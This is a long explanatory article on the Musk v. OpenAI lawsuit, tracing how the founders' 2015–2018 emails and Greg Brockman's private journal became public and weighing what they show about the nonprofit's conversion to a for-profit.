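# Discovery documents in Musk v. OpenAI: Greg Brockman's journal and the founders' early messages

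## How the founders' private papers became public

*Musk v. Altman* is a US lawsuit over how OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, turned from a nonprofit laboratory into a commercial business. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped found the nonprofit and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He later accused its other leaders of misleading him about what it would become. Drew reported in *Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit in Victory for Altman* that the jury rejected his claims in May 2026 and the judge agreed that he had filed too late. By then the two sides had put the founders' emails and texts from 2015 onward into the public record, along with parts of a private journal by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

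Public debate about these papers mixes up four claims that need separate evidence: that the founders preferred a for-profit company, that they promised Musk to stay a nonprofit, that they meant to deceive him, and that Musk knew enough that he should have sued years before he did. The first can be true while the rest are false, and much of the confusion comes from treating a document that bears on one claim as proof of another.

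### The people and the case

Musk, Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 with several other researchers. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, ran the startup incubator Y Combinator at the time. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher whom Musk helped recruit from Google, became OpenAI's chief scientist. Musk and Altman were its first co-chairs.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the federal case in Oakland, California, set out the largely undisputed history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk gave about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. In 2017 the founders came to think that advanced AI would cost more than donors would give. They discussed several new structures, including a for-profit affiliate and a tie to Tesla, but did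 not agree on one. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying the rent until September 2020. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which offered investors and employees a capped return. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the for-profit side.

Many of the messages in the case went through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI calls her Musk's liaison at the time. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described her as "a conduit between Musk and OpenAI" and let the defendants question witnesses about her relationship with Musk, which his own lawyer called "at times a romantic relationship". The judge considered the relationship highly relevant to Zilis's credibility.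 In this dispute, an email from Brockman to Zilis about the nonprofit is therefore something close to an email to Musk, though it is unclear how faithfully she passed things on.

Musk first sued in state court in San Francisco in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed again in federal court in August. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, later became a defendant. By the beginning of 2026, four claims remained against the OpenAI defendants in the first phase of the case: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Musk had started a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI has consistently described the suit as harassment by a rival. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg, in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" and enriched themselves.

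A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets for the donor's charitable purpose. Under California law, creating one requires a donor who shows an intention to do so, property to put in the trust, and a charitable purpose. Musk argued that his donations had created a trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. His fraud claims depended on what Altman and Brockman had told him, particularly their assurances, direct or through Zilis, that they supported keeping the nonprofit.

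OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, here Musk. Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request on 15 January 2026, writing that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. She decided only that a jury should hear the claims, though some press coverage of her order did not make this clear.

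Musk also had to file within the limitations period, which often starts when the claimant knew or should have known of the wrong. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion that he had three years for the fraud claims and two for part of the unjust-enrichment claim. Three years before August 2024 was August 2021, well after the talks of 2017 and the announcement of 2019. What Musk knew, and when, could therefore decide the case regardless of what Brockman had written.

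### Discovery, sealing and exhibits

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, often at a deposition, a recorded session in which the opposing lawyers question a witness before trial. Both Musk and OpenAI had to produce documents. In July 2025 a magistrate judge, a junior judge who handles disputes of this kind, held Musk responsible for producing his business emails from across his companies, according to *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk* (Koenig, 2025) reported that in September OpenAI had to hand over key planning documents on its restructuring, despite its objection that they could influence a future takeover bid by Musk. Discovery also covered the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. *OpenAI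 Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported an order for the company's documents on the firing, and MLex (2025) reported a ruling that Sutskever must produce a memo about Brockman that the board had reviewed beforehand.

Material from discovery normally stays between the parties. It becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing as an exhibit or shows it at trial. Even then, a party can ask the judge to seal all or part of it, and if only part is sealed, the public gets a version with those passages blacked out. Federal courts in California require compelling reasons to seal papers attached to a summary-judgment motion, because a judge may end a case based on them. That rule partly explains why so much came out in January 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers was considering OpenAI's motion.

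How a document became public affects how far readers can trust the selection. Musk and OpenAI's leaders each had copies of the emails they had sent one another, so either side could publish the ones that helped it without a court order. Musk had no copy of Brockman's journal, so his lawyers could quote it only after obtaining it in discovery. They then picked the lines that hurt OpenAI most.

### The releases in order

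OpenAI was the first to publish, releasing some of its correspondence with Musk in a blog post in March 2024, within days of the state lawsuit. It used the messages to argue that he had known about and supported the plan for a for-profit. Musk responded in November 2024 by filing a larger set of the founders' emails in federal court, and in December OpenAI published a second post with more messages from the same years. Each release came from a party trying to support its own case, and drew mainly on messages that the other side had also seen.

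The journal entered the court file in autumn 2025 with the summary judgment filings. OpenAI filed a redacted public version of its motion on 17 October. Musk's lawyers responded with a long series of exhibits, including passages from the journal (Exhibits 43, 45 and 46) and Brockman's deposition (Exhibit 24).

The January 2026 unsealing happened in stages, and accounts of it do not fully agree. Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* reports that more than 100 documents were unsealed in a single day. According to Particle.news in *Judge Clears Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit for March Jury Trial*, a 2017 journal entry was unsealed around the time of the 7 January hearing. On 15 January, Gonzalez Rogers quoted several entries in her order. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, had read thousands of pages of evidence by 16 January. Yet on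 18 January the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), still described the journal as under seal apart from the judge's quotations. The blog soon had the exhibits and discussed Brockman's testimony about the journal in *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*. The most likely explanation is that the parties refiled the exhibits in batches as the court lifted the seal.

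OpenAI answered on 16 January with *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The post accuses Musk of cherry-picking and prints longer passages from the journal and from notes of a 2017 call, showing in blue the words that Musk's lawyers had quoted. Discovery had forced the release of part of the journal, and OpenAI then chose how much more to publish. Its excerpt from the most disputed entry, dated 6 November 2017, is much fuller than anything in Musk's brief, but it also omits text in the middle, marked by a bracketed ellipsis.

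Lawyers for newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York learned of the journal from the unsealed Musk filings and asked OpenAI for it. OpenAI refused. In a letter to the court on 30 January, Susman Godfrey (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm, complained that OpenAI had never searched the journal for the copyright case, though it had already produced at least portions of it for Musk. According to the firm, OpenAI replied that it might not be able to collect what press reports called a personal diary. The firm countered that Brockman used it to think about work. On 9 March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of the journal to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order did not itself make any new entry public.

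The last documents became public through the trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by three o'clock each afternoon. When the parties asked to seal papers about Musk's private life, she refused most of the request and let him black out one sentence. Jury selection began on 27 April, and The Verge's running list, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), collected emails, photographs and corporate documents going back to before the laboratory had a name. The daily rule gave the public whole exhibits, where earlier filings had often given a line or two, but it covered only what lawyers had chosen to put before the jury.

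### The journal as a record

People have given the journal several names, usually ones that suit their purposes. Musk's lawyers called it a "diary", which suggests confession. The copyright plaintiffs, who needed it to be a business record, called it a "notebook". Gonzalez Rogers wrote "electronic notes", and OpenAI says "journal".

Brockman's journal is a set of typed notes that he has kept for himself since 2010, when he was a student. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages, though Brockman put the number of entries at about 100 in his testimony. The journal has no entries about OpenAI after 2023. Brockman testified that he was not ashamed of any of it but found its exposure "very painful". He also said that the entries are a stream of consciousness in which he tries out different points of view, and that he sometimes wrote down other people's thoughts, or copied in their messages, to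 think them over.

As a defendant, Brockman has an obvious interest in giving this explanation, but the longer text supports it to some extent. In the entry of 6 November 2017, as OpenAI printed it, some lines carry a speaker's name, like minutes of a meeting. Others report what Musk had said without naming him, so OpenAI coloured them purple to keep readers from taking them for Brockman's own views. The explanation is much less convincing for other lines, including some of the most damaging, which are plainly Brockman's own conclusions.

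The wording varies slightly between copies. Gonzalez Rogers quotes Brockman as writing "don't want to say that we're committed", while OpenAI's text and the New York letter both have "don't wanna say". Susman Godfrey printed one sentence twice on the same page, ending once in "sounds great at all" and once in "sounds great and all". Neither slip alters the argument, but both are a reason to check a quotation against the longest version available before relying heavily on it.

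A private note has an advantage over testimony given years later as evidence of intention. Brockman wrote his 2017 entries with no lawsuit in view and nobody to persuade, so they are good evidence of what he wanted and what troubled him on a particular day. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan, since someone who thinks on paper will write down options he later abandons. They are weaker still as evidence of what Altman and Sutskever intended, because they give only Brockman's account of the two men.

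The journal alone is weak evidence of a promise. A promise has to be made to someone, so the proof must come mainly from what Brockman and Altman sent to Musk or Zilis. If Brockman wrote that a certain statement would be a lie, the entry shows that he saw the danger in making it, but the emails are the place to check whether he or anyone else made it. Evidence of what Musk knew, and how early, has to come from his own correspondence and testimony.

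## What the founders told one another about the nonprofit, 2015 to 2018

In their early messages, the founders discussed three matters that lawyers on both sides later conflated: what OpenAI was for, what legal form should serve that purpose, and who should control it. They hardly disagreed about the purpose, which was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, before Google's DeepMind did, and to share the benefits widely. All four founders changed their position on legal form at least once in under three years, but the issue they fell out over was control.

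### A nonprofit, with doubts: 2015 and 2016

Altman suggested the nonprofit in May 2015, when he asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff would get startup-like pay. In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it. Musk replied "Agree on all". By October Musk was warier, and told Altman that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

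*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, December 2024) begins its argument with an email of 20 November 2015. Altman had just described a Delaware nonprofit tied to Y Combinator. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary company with shareholders. OpenAI takes this to mean that he questioned the nonprofit from the start, and the reply does show that he was comfortable with a for-profit. But he gave a narrower reason, that paying staff a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", and wrote nothing about needing investors. OpenAI prints this complaint about pay in the full email but cuts it from its summary.

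Another email from the same month supports Musk's case better. According to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code) whose surplus revenue "would just flow to cash reserves". He probably wrote this a few days after the C corp remark, because he opened by praising a call with Brockman, and Brockman followed up on such a call on 22 November. On 8 December Musk drafted the launch announcement, describing a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns and adding that "we believe the goal and the structure are right". He had accepted the nonprofit by the launch, but nobody in these emails made any promise about how long it would last.

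OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, on the same day. The copy attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator limits the organisation to charitable and educational purposes and rules out private gain. Under it, OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. (The version shown at trial mentions AGI and drops open source, so it is probably a later amendment.) These commitments are firmer than anything in the emails, and they support Musk's claim that his money went to a charity with a stated purpose. But the certificate neither promises him that OpenAI would never own a company nor bans it from owning one, and the bylaws let the directors, acting as members, vote on amending the certificate or transferring substantially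 all the assets.

Musk also says he donated on condition that OpenAI be open source. On 2 January 2016 he forwarded a message in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Sutskever answered that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open", and that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, treats this reply as agreement, which it plainly was. The counterclaims leave out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he called sharing everything the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". That makes the early openness look partly tactical, but Musk had agreed to that part of the message too.

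Musk did not object in May 2016 either, when Brockman wrote to him that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". In December he emailed associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because it lacked urgency. He did not send the email to his co-founders, but it shows that he had his own doubts before the for-profit talks began.

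### Summer 2017: the case for a company

The need for money led the founders to reconsider OpenAI's legal form. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that it could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that finding the funding was the biggest factor outside their direct control.

The next evening Brockman texted Zilis about a meeting with Musk. He reported Musk's view that the nonprofit was "def the right one early on" but "may not be the right one now", and added that he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI's counterclaims omit the first phrase and present the second as Musk's own words, though it is Brockman's paraphrase. The paraphrase is probably fair, since Brockman wrote it the same day to Musk's own aide, who did not correct it. But Brockman described Musk as doubting the structure,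 not as having decided to drop it, and mentioned in the same text that Musk was about to ask someone for a donation.

On 21 July, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans with the comment "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman answered "100% agreed" and proposed a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit combining research and hardware from 2018, and at some point a government project. Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss. He didn't use the word "for-profit" in this exchange, but he almost certainly saw it in Brockman's reply. So in July, Brockman was not hiding his preference from Musk.

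On 11 August OpenAI's software beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was "Time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event". OpenAI says the next step was a for-profit, which Zilis's correspondence establishes, though the email alone does not. That month she and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, discussed filing for a for-profit branch, and she told him that "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely".

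On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a recap of Brockman and Sutskever's thinking as seven open questions, including how much control he needed and for how long, how much time he would spend and on what, how to divide the shares, and how much to raise. None was about whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit, which suggests that everyone involved already assumed it would not. The pair would accept Musk having more control if he gave more time, but not if he gave less. According to Zilis, their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to "go start a company". In Musk's favour, he was already telling them to build any startup elsewhere. But the recap was mostly about limiting his power, which seems to be what annoyed him.

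On the same day, California's attorney general received OpenAI's registration form, in which OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and eager to share its plans openly. The form gave no hint that the founders were by then negotiating shares in a company. This may have been carelessness, because the form invites charities to reuse text from their tax-exemption application, which OpenAI had made in 2016.

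### Shares, board seats and Musk's B-corp

In September Birchall sent Musk a table of proposed shareholdings, which he attributed to Sutskever and Brockman. Musk would get 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would get 11.01% each. The remaining 15.77% was evidently for the employees, whom the table listed by name. Musk could have won a simple shareholder vote even if everyone else had opposed him.

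Brockman and Sutskever drew up this table, but they seem to have built it around the majority that OpenAI says Musk demanded. Brockman had started from equal shares. According to OpenAI, Zilis texted him on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60%. Brockman and Sutskever also pressed Musk on the details. When they proposed another version, with notes on how much each founder could invest, he answered, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." The founders never agreed on a plan, though AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI according to Greg Brockman* reports that Zilis recalled more than 20 variations.

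The board mattered more than the shares because it held the power in most versions of the proposal. Sutskever suggested an even split, with three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk replied on 13 September that he should appoint four members, and described how the board would then grow.

| Stage | Musk's seats | Whole board | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's suggestion | 3 | 6 | 50% |
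| Musk's terms at the start | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Musk's rough target | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| The size he thought more likely | 4 | 16 | 25% |

Musk called 25% his "min comfort level". OpenAI's counterclaims quote him as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but omit the rest of the sentence, "but this will change quickly". They do say that he wanted sole control "at least in the short term". According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*, Musk testified at trial that he wanted a majority that would be diluted over time, because he was providing most of the capital and "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction".

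His email supports that account of his intentions, but the rules he proposed did not guarantee it. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two could therefore keep a newcomer out, and Musk would have appointed four. His share would have fallen from 57% to 25% only if his own appointees let it. (The other three founders could have blocked newcomers too, though doing so would have left him in charge.)

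Meanwhile Musk went ahead with the company. He texted Zilis and others, "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp," and added that he had promised it to Brockman and Sutskever. B-corp was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On 15 September Birchall registered one in Delaware under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

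This is OpenAI's best evidence on legal form. If Musk had obtained a promise that OpenAI would always be purely a nonprofit, he would not have registered a for-profit to succeed it. Musk answers that the company was meant to serve the charity, and Brockman's notes of a September call do record Musk saying that the nonprofit should continue in some form. Both points can be true, and together they weaken the simplest version of each side's story. Musk was willing to put a for-profit at the centre of OpenAI, but nothing he wrote shows him willing to do it without the nonprofit, or without a large say in it himself. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that as early as March 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she cited evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

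### "Honest Thoughts" and the ultimatum

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They told Musk they would give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" to work with him. But they wrote that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, yet he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep his power once the company was close to AGI, whatever he intended at the time, and that this could produce an "AGI dictatorship".

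OpenAI's counterclaims use the email to show Altman, Brockman and Sutskever united against Musk, but it also shows that Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman. They told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment, did not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". They credited him with holding firm on control when they had been ready to ignore the issue, which partly supports Musk's testimony that Altman turned them against Musk's terms. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. That admission fits Musk's account of founders tempted by money, although they made it to Musk directly.

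In the email, they wrote of "the company that we'll create" and objected only to who would run it. They did not ask to go back to a nonprofit. Two recollections from OpenAI's side explain some of the alarm. OpenAI says that Musk told them on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that when his co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said "maybe I should pass it to my children". Both accounts come from parties to the case, years later, so they deserve less weight than the email.

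Musk replied nine minutes after the message arrived. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". In another message, he said that the earlier terms were off the table and that he was not pressing them to accept those terms.

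On Musk's reading, this email made the condition on his money explicit. OpenAI argues in its counterclaims that he wrote it out of pique, because he would not take part in a for-profit he could not control. The timing supports OpenAI on his motive, but he still set a condition, even if he did so in anger, and a reader of this email would know that he did not want his donations to pay for someone else's company. It is less clear what commitment he wanted. "Stay" could mean that OpenAI must stay a nonprofit, or that Brockman and Sutskever must stay at OpenAI. He probably meant both, as he was worried about paying for a lab whose leaders would then leave and take its ideas with them.

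### The assurances

Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's post gives his message the same time as Musk's, 2:17 p.m., but the copy filed in court dates it to the next morning. Of the two options Musk had given, Altman clearly chose the nonprofit. "Remain" implies more consistency than he had shown, since he had spent weeks negotiating a for-profit that he wanted to lead. He also expressed only an attitude, and did not say how long it would last or what he would do if donations fell short.

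Musk received the next assurance through Zilis, who told him on 22 September that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure", and that they knew this would require "a guarantee that they won't go off doing something else". Musk replied "Ok". The judge cited this email when she sent the case to trial, Bloomberg reported, and it is among the strongest documents Musk has. Although it gave Musk the assurance he wanted, it also shows that Brockman and Sutskever had not yet given the guarantee, and that he knew it. Zilis was relaying a conversation, so the exact words are hers.

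That evening she wrote that Altman was "great" with keeping the nonprofit, and that in the past day almost everyone at OpenAI had learned that the for-profit was not happening. This is stronger evidence that he meant it than his exclamation mark, because a decision is harder to reverse once the staff have been told. There was also a financial reason: Holden Karnofsky, a leader in the effective altruism movement, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. The nonprofit still had to find its funding. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions.

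According to OpenAI's 2026 reply to Musk, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October what Musk wanted from them. To "commit", they should give him two more board seats, agree not to quit for some time, and sign a non-solicit agreement, which would stop them recruiting colleagues if they left. OpenAI says they considered this but never accepted, and that when they asked whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, Zilis said perhaps, but not for six to nine months. If this is accurate, Musk still had not ruled out a for-profit, and the commitment was mainly meant to keep people in place. The account fits the word "guarantee" in Zilis's September email, but OpenAI wrote it for a lawsuit. Brockman's journal shows that by November he and Sutskever privately still preferred the B-corp.

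### January 2018 and Musk's exit

Over the winter the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk agreed in mid-January to raise $10 billion this way, through a for-profit subsidiary. The emails show only that Musk knew of the plan, let it proceed and agreed to a consultation about it. On 21 January Altman told Musk that the safety team had concerns about the offering and that Altman wanted to consult the rest of the staff in confidence. Musk replied "Absolutely".

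On 31 January Musk came out against it. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only ways forward were to greatly expand OpenAI, greatly expand AI work at Tesla, or both. The email does not propose a merger, although OpenAI's post puts it under a heading in which Musk predicts failure unless OpenAI merges into Tesla. Musk wrote that expanding OpenAI would take "a major increase in funds donated" and a stronger board, so he was still describing a charity.

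OpenAI says that Musk had already proposed folding the laboratory into Tesla in late 2017, and Brockman weighed the option in his notes that November. Hours after Musk's email, Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, argued for it again. He told Musk that a "for-profit pivot" might bring in investment but would distract from research, and that the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI's counterclaims join the two phrases into a single proposal and attribute it to Musk, although Karpathy had offered them as alternatives. The counterclaims are fair enough in substance, because Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, adding that Karpathy was "exactly right" and Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

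Brockman had already answered Musk's first email late on the 31st. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that to keep it they must "Try our best to remain a non-profit", because their duty should be to humanity. Of all the messages Brockman sent Musk in this period, this comes closest to an assurance, and he sent it less than three months after the journal entries that Musk's lawyers quote against him. The line could easily have reassured a donor who read it alone, but "try our best" allows for failure, and Musk could see the likely alternative in the same email. Earlier in it, Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", and he added that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

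Musk left the board on 20 February. OpenAI says that at a farewell meeting he encouraged the staff to pursue the billions they needed however they could. In texts from around that time, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to, and said he would try to move three or four people to Tesla. He wrote that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" with him focused on Tesla. He did not give the loss of the nonprofit as a reason for leaving in any of his messages from those weeks.

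## What Brockman's journal says, and the two readings of it

While Brockman negotiated with Musk in 2017, he typed notes to himself. Musk's lawyers used them to argue that Brockman and his co-founders had privately decided on a for-profit while letting Musk believe OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI responded in January 2026 that the lawyers had quoted the notes selectively to support this argument. They had in some places, but OpenAI also left out lines, some of which came up at trial.

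### The September call

Musk's lawyers wrote in one filing that Musk had insisted during the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The phrase comes from Brockman's notes of a September call with Musk and Sutskever. Musk said the coming weeks were a top priority for him because they had to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the same remark, he described the new entity as a "B-corp or C-corp or something".

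The lawyers supplied the word "remain," which reverses the meaning, because Musk was talking about moving from a nonprofit to a company. Although they acknowledged in the same paragraph that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm, this is still the most misleading quotation in the passages OpenAI answered.

OpenAI overstates its case too. It says that Sutskever, not Musk, suggested connecting the for-profit to the mission, but Musk had asked for something "essentially philanthropic" before Sutskever mentioned structure. It also says that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls the company and owns part of it. In the notes, Musk said only that he would not shut the nonprofit down and that it should exist "in some form". Nobody on the call discussed what it would own or control. Sutskever had no opinion on keeping the nonprofit, as long as the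 main entity had "something fundamentally philanthropic".

The notes still embarrassed Brockman at trial. Lopatto (2026), who covered the case live for The Verge, reported that Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman whether the nonprofit should still be a philanthropic endeavour, and Brockman answered with a forceful "no". Molo then showed him Musk's words from the call, and Lopatto thought Brockman looked "pretty shifty". The exchange hurt Brockman as a witness, but the full note helps OpenAI more than Musk because it records Musk himself planning the move to a company.

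### The order of the November entry

By 6 November 2017, the talks about a for-profit had failed and, according to OpenAI, Musk was pressing for a merger with Tesla. Brockman's journal entry for that day was Exhibit 43 at summary judgment and Exhibit 161 at trial. Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* reports that Brockman wrote it before and after a meeting with Musk.

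The order matters because Brockman was working out what he might tell Musk before the meeting and reacting to what had happened after it. Fortune (2026) placed the "lie" passage after the meeting, which makes it look like a confession about something Brockman had just told Musk. In the text OpenAI published, the passage comes well before Musk's side of the conversation, and the next line is a draft of what to say to him.

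| What Brockman wrote | Before or after meeting Musk | In the passages of Musk's filing that OpenAI answered |
|---|---|---|
| He and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" | Probably before | Quoted |
| They "cannot say" they are committed to the nonprofit | Before | Quoted |
| What they should tell Musk instead | Before | Left out |
| "we want him out" | Before | Left out |
| Musk's story will "correctly" be that they weren't honest | Before | Quoted without its last three words |
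| Musk's views on raising money | After | Left out |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" | After | Quoted |

The first row is less certain than the others because OpenAI printed that part as a separate excerpt. The excerpt comes from notes of a breakfast with Sutskever, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) describes the "lie" passage as part of the same notes. If that is right, the breakfast came first.

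### What Brockman and Sutskever wanted

Musk's lawyers introduced the breakfast line by writing that his co-founders "secretly had other plans", but the line itself expresses a wish. Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", that they also wanted to get back to work, and that it was "not super clear how we get there". The same entry describes a three-way conversation in which Sutskever expressed a milder preference, "some pref for b-corp", and said he could be happy in the nonprofit. Altman called his own views weakly held. He cared more about keeping the other two motivated, and told them that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp".

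Elsewhere in the entry, Brockman ranked the options: a "b-corp w/ appropriate control structure", then a "non-profit w/ lots of funding", and last "us quitting and doing our own thing". He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. The ranking is good evidence that they seriously considered the nonprofit, but as a second choice that depended on money they did not have. It also shows that Altman, who had told Musk six weeks earlier that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, would readily have given it up if his colleagues wanted to.

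### What "committed" meant

In the most quoted passage, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that he did not want to say it because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read this as an intention to deceive. The Next Web went much further and reported that Brockman had described his public commitment to the nonprofit mission as "a lie", when he had written that a particular statement would turn out to be a lie if they made it and then converted.

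OpenAI argues that "commit" referred to the terms Zilis had passed on in October: extra board seats for Musk, and promises not to quit or recruit colleagues. On this reading, Brockman was refusing to accept a deal he might not keep. The September emails in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* partly support this reading. Musk's demand for "a firm commitment to stay" and the answer Zilis brought him were both partly about keeping the two men at OpenAI.

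But those terms alone cannot explain the word "lie". Brockman could have kept every promise, giving Musk the board seats, staying in his job and recruiting nobody, and still have been working for a B-corp three months later. Converting would have made him a liar only if accepting the terms also meant telling Musk that the nonprofit would continue. OpenAI nearly concedes this when it says Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and later create a for-profit without his approval.

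Brockman probably had a modest statement in mind, for example that they honestly meant to carry on as a nonprofit for the time being. Converting within three months would have made even that a lie. The quoted lines sound so bad on their own because "committed" can also be read as a promise never to convert, which would readily explain the word "lie". By accepting Musk's terms, they would have committed themselves to carrying on with the nonprofit.

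Whichever meaning is right, Brockman was explaining why they should not make the statement. In the next line, which begins "statement must be" and which Musk's lawyers left out, he set out a more cautious message that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". He guessed that the outlook would be totally different after OpenAI's work on a robot hand and on five-a-side Dota, and that they would need at most $150 million for 2018. He seems to have told Musk something close to this. According to Lopatto, he said that they wanted more results within the nonprofit and would raise money there.

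Fortune's version of the meeting is worse for OpenAI, because it reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If they did, they told him almost exactly what Brockman had just written that they could not say. OpenAI's excerpt doesn't show whether they did, because the bracketed ellipsis comes just before Musk's reply, where Brockman would naturally have noted what they told him. Musk replied that raising money was very hard but that they should go ahead and try, which fits a request for time to raise money better than a promise.

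Brockman testified at trial that he never gave Musk the firm commitment, and Musk never resumed his quarterly payments (Lopatto and Field, 2026). *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reported that Brockman more broadly denied ever committing to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

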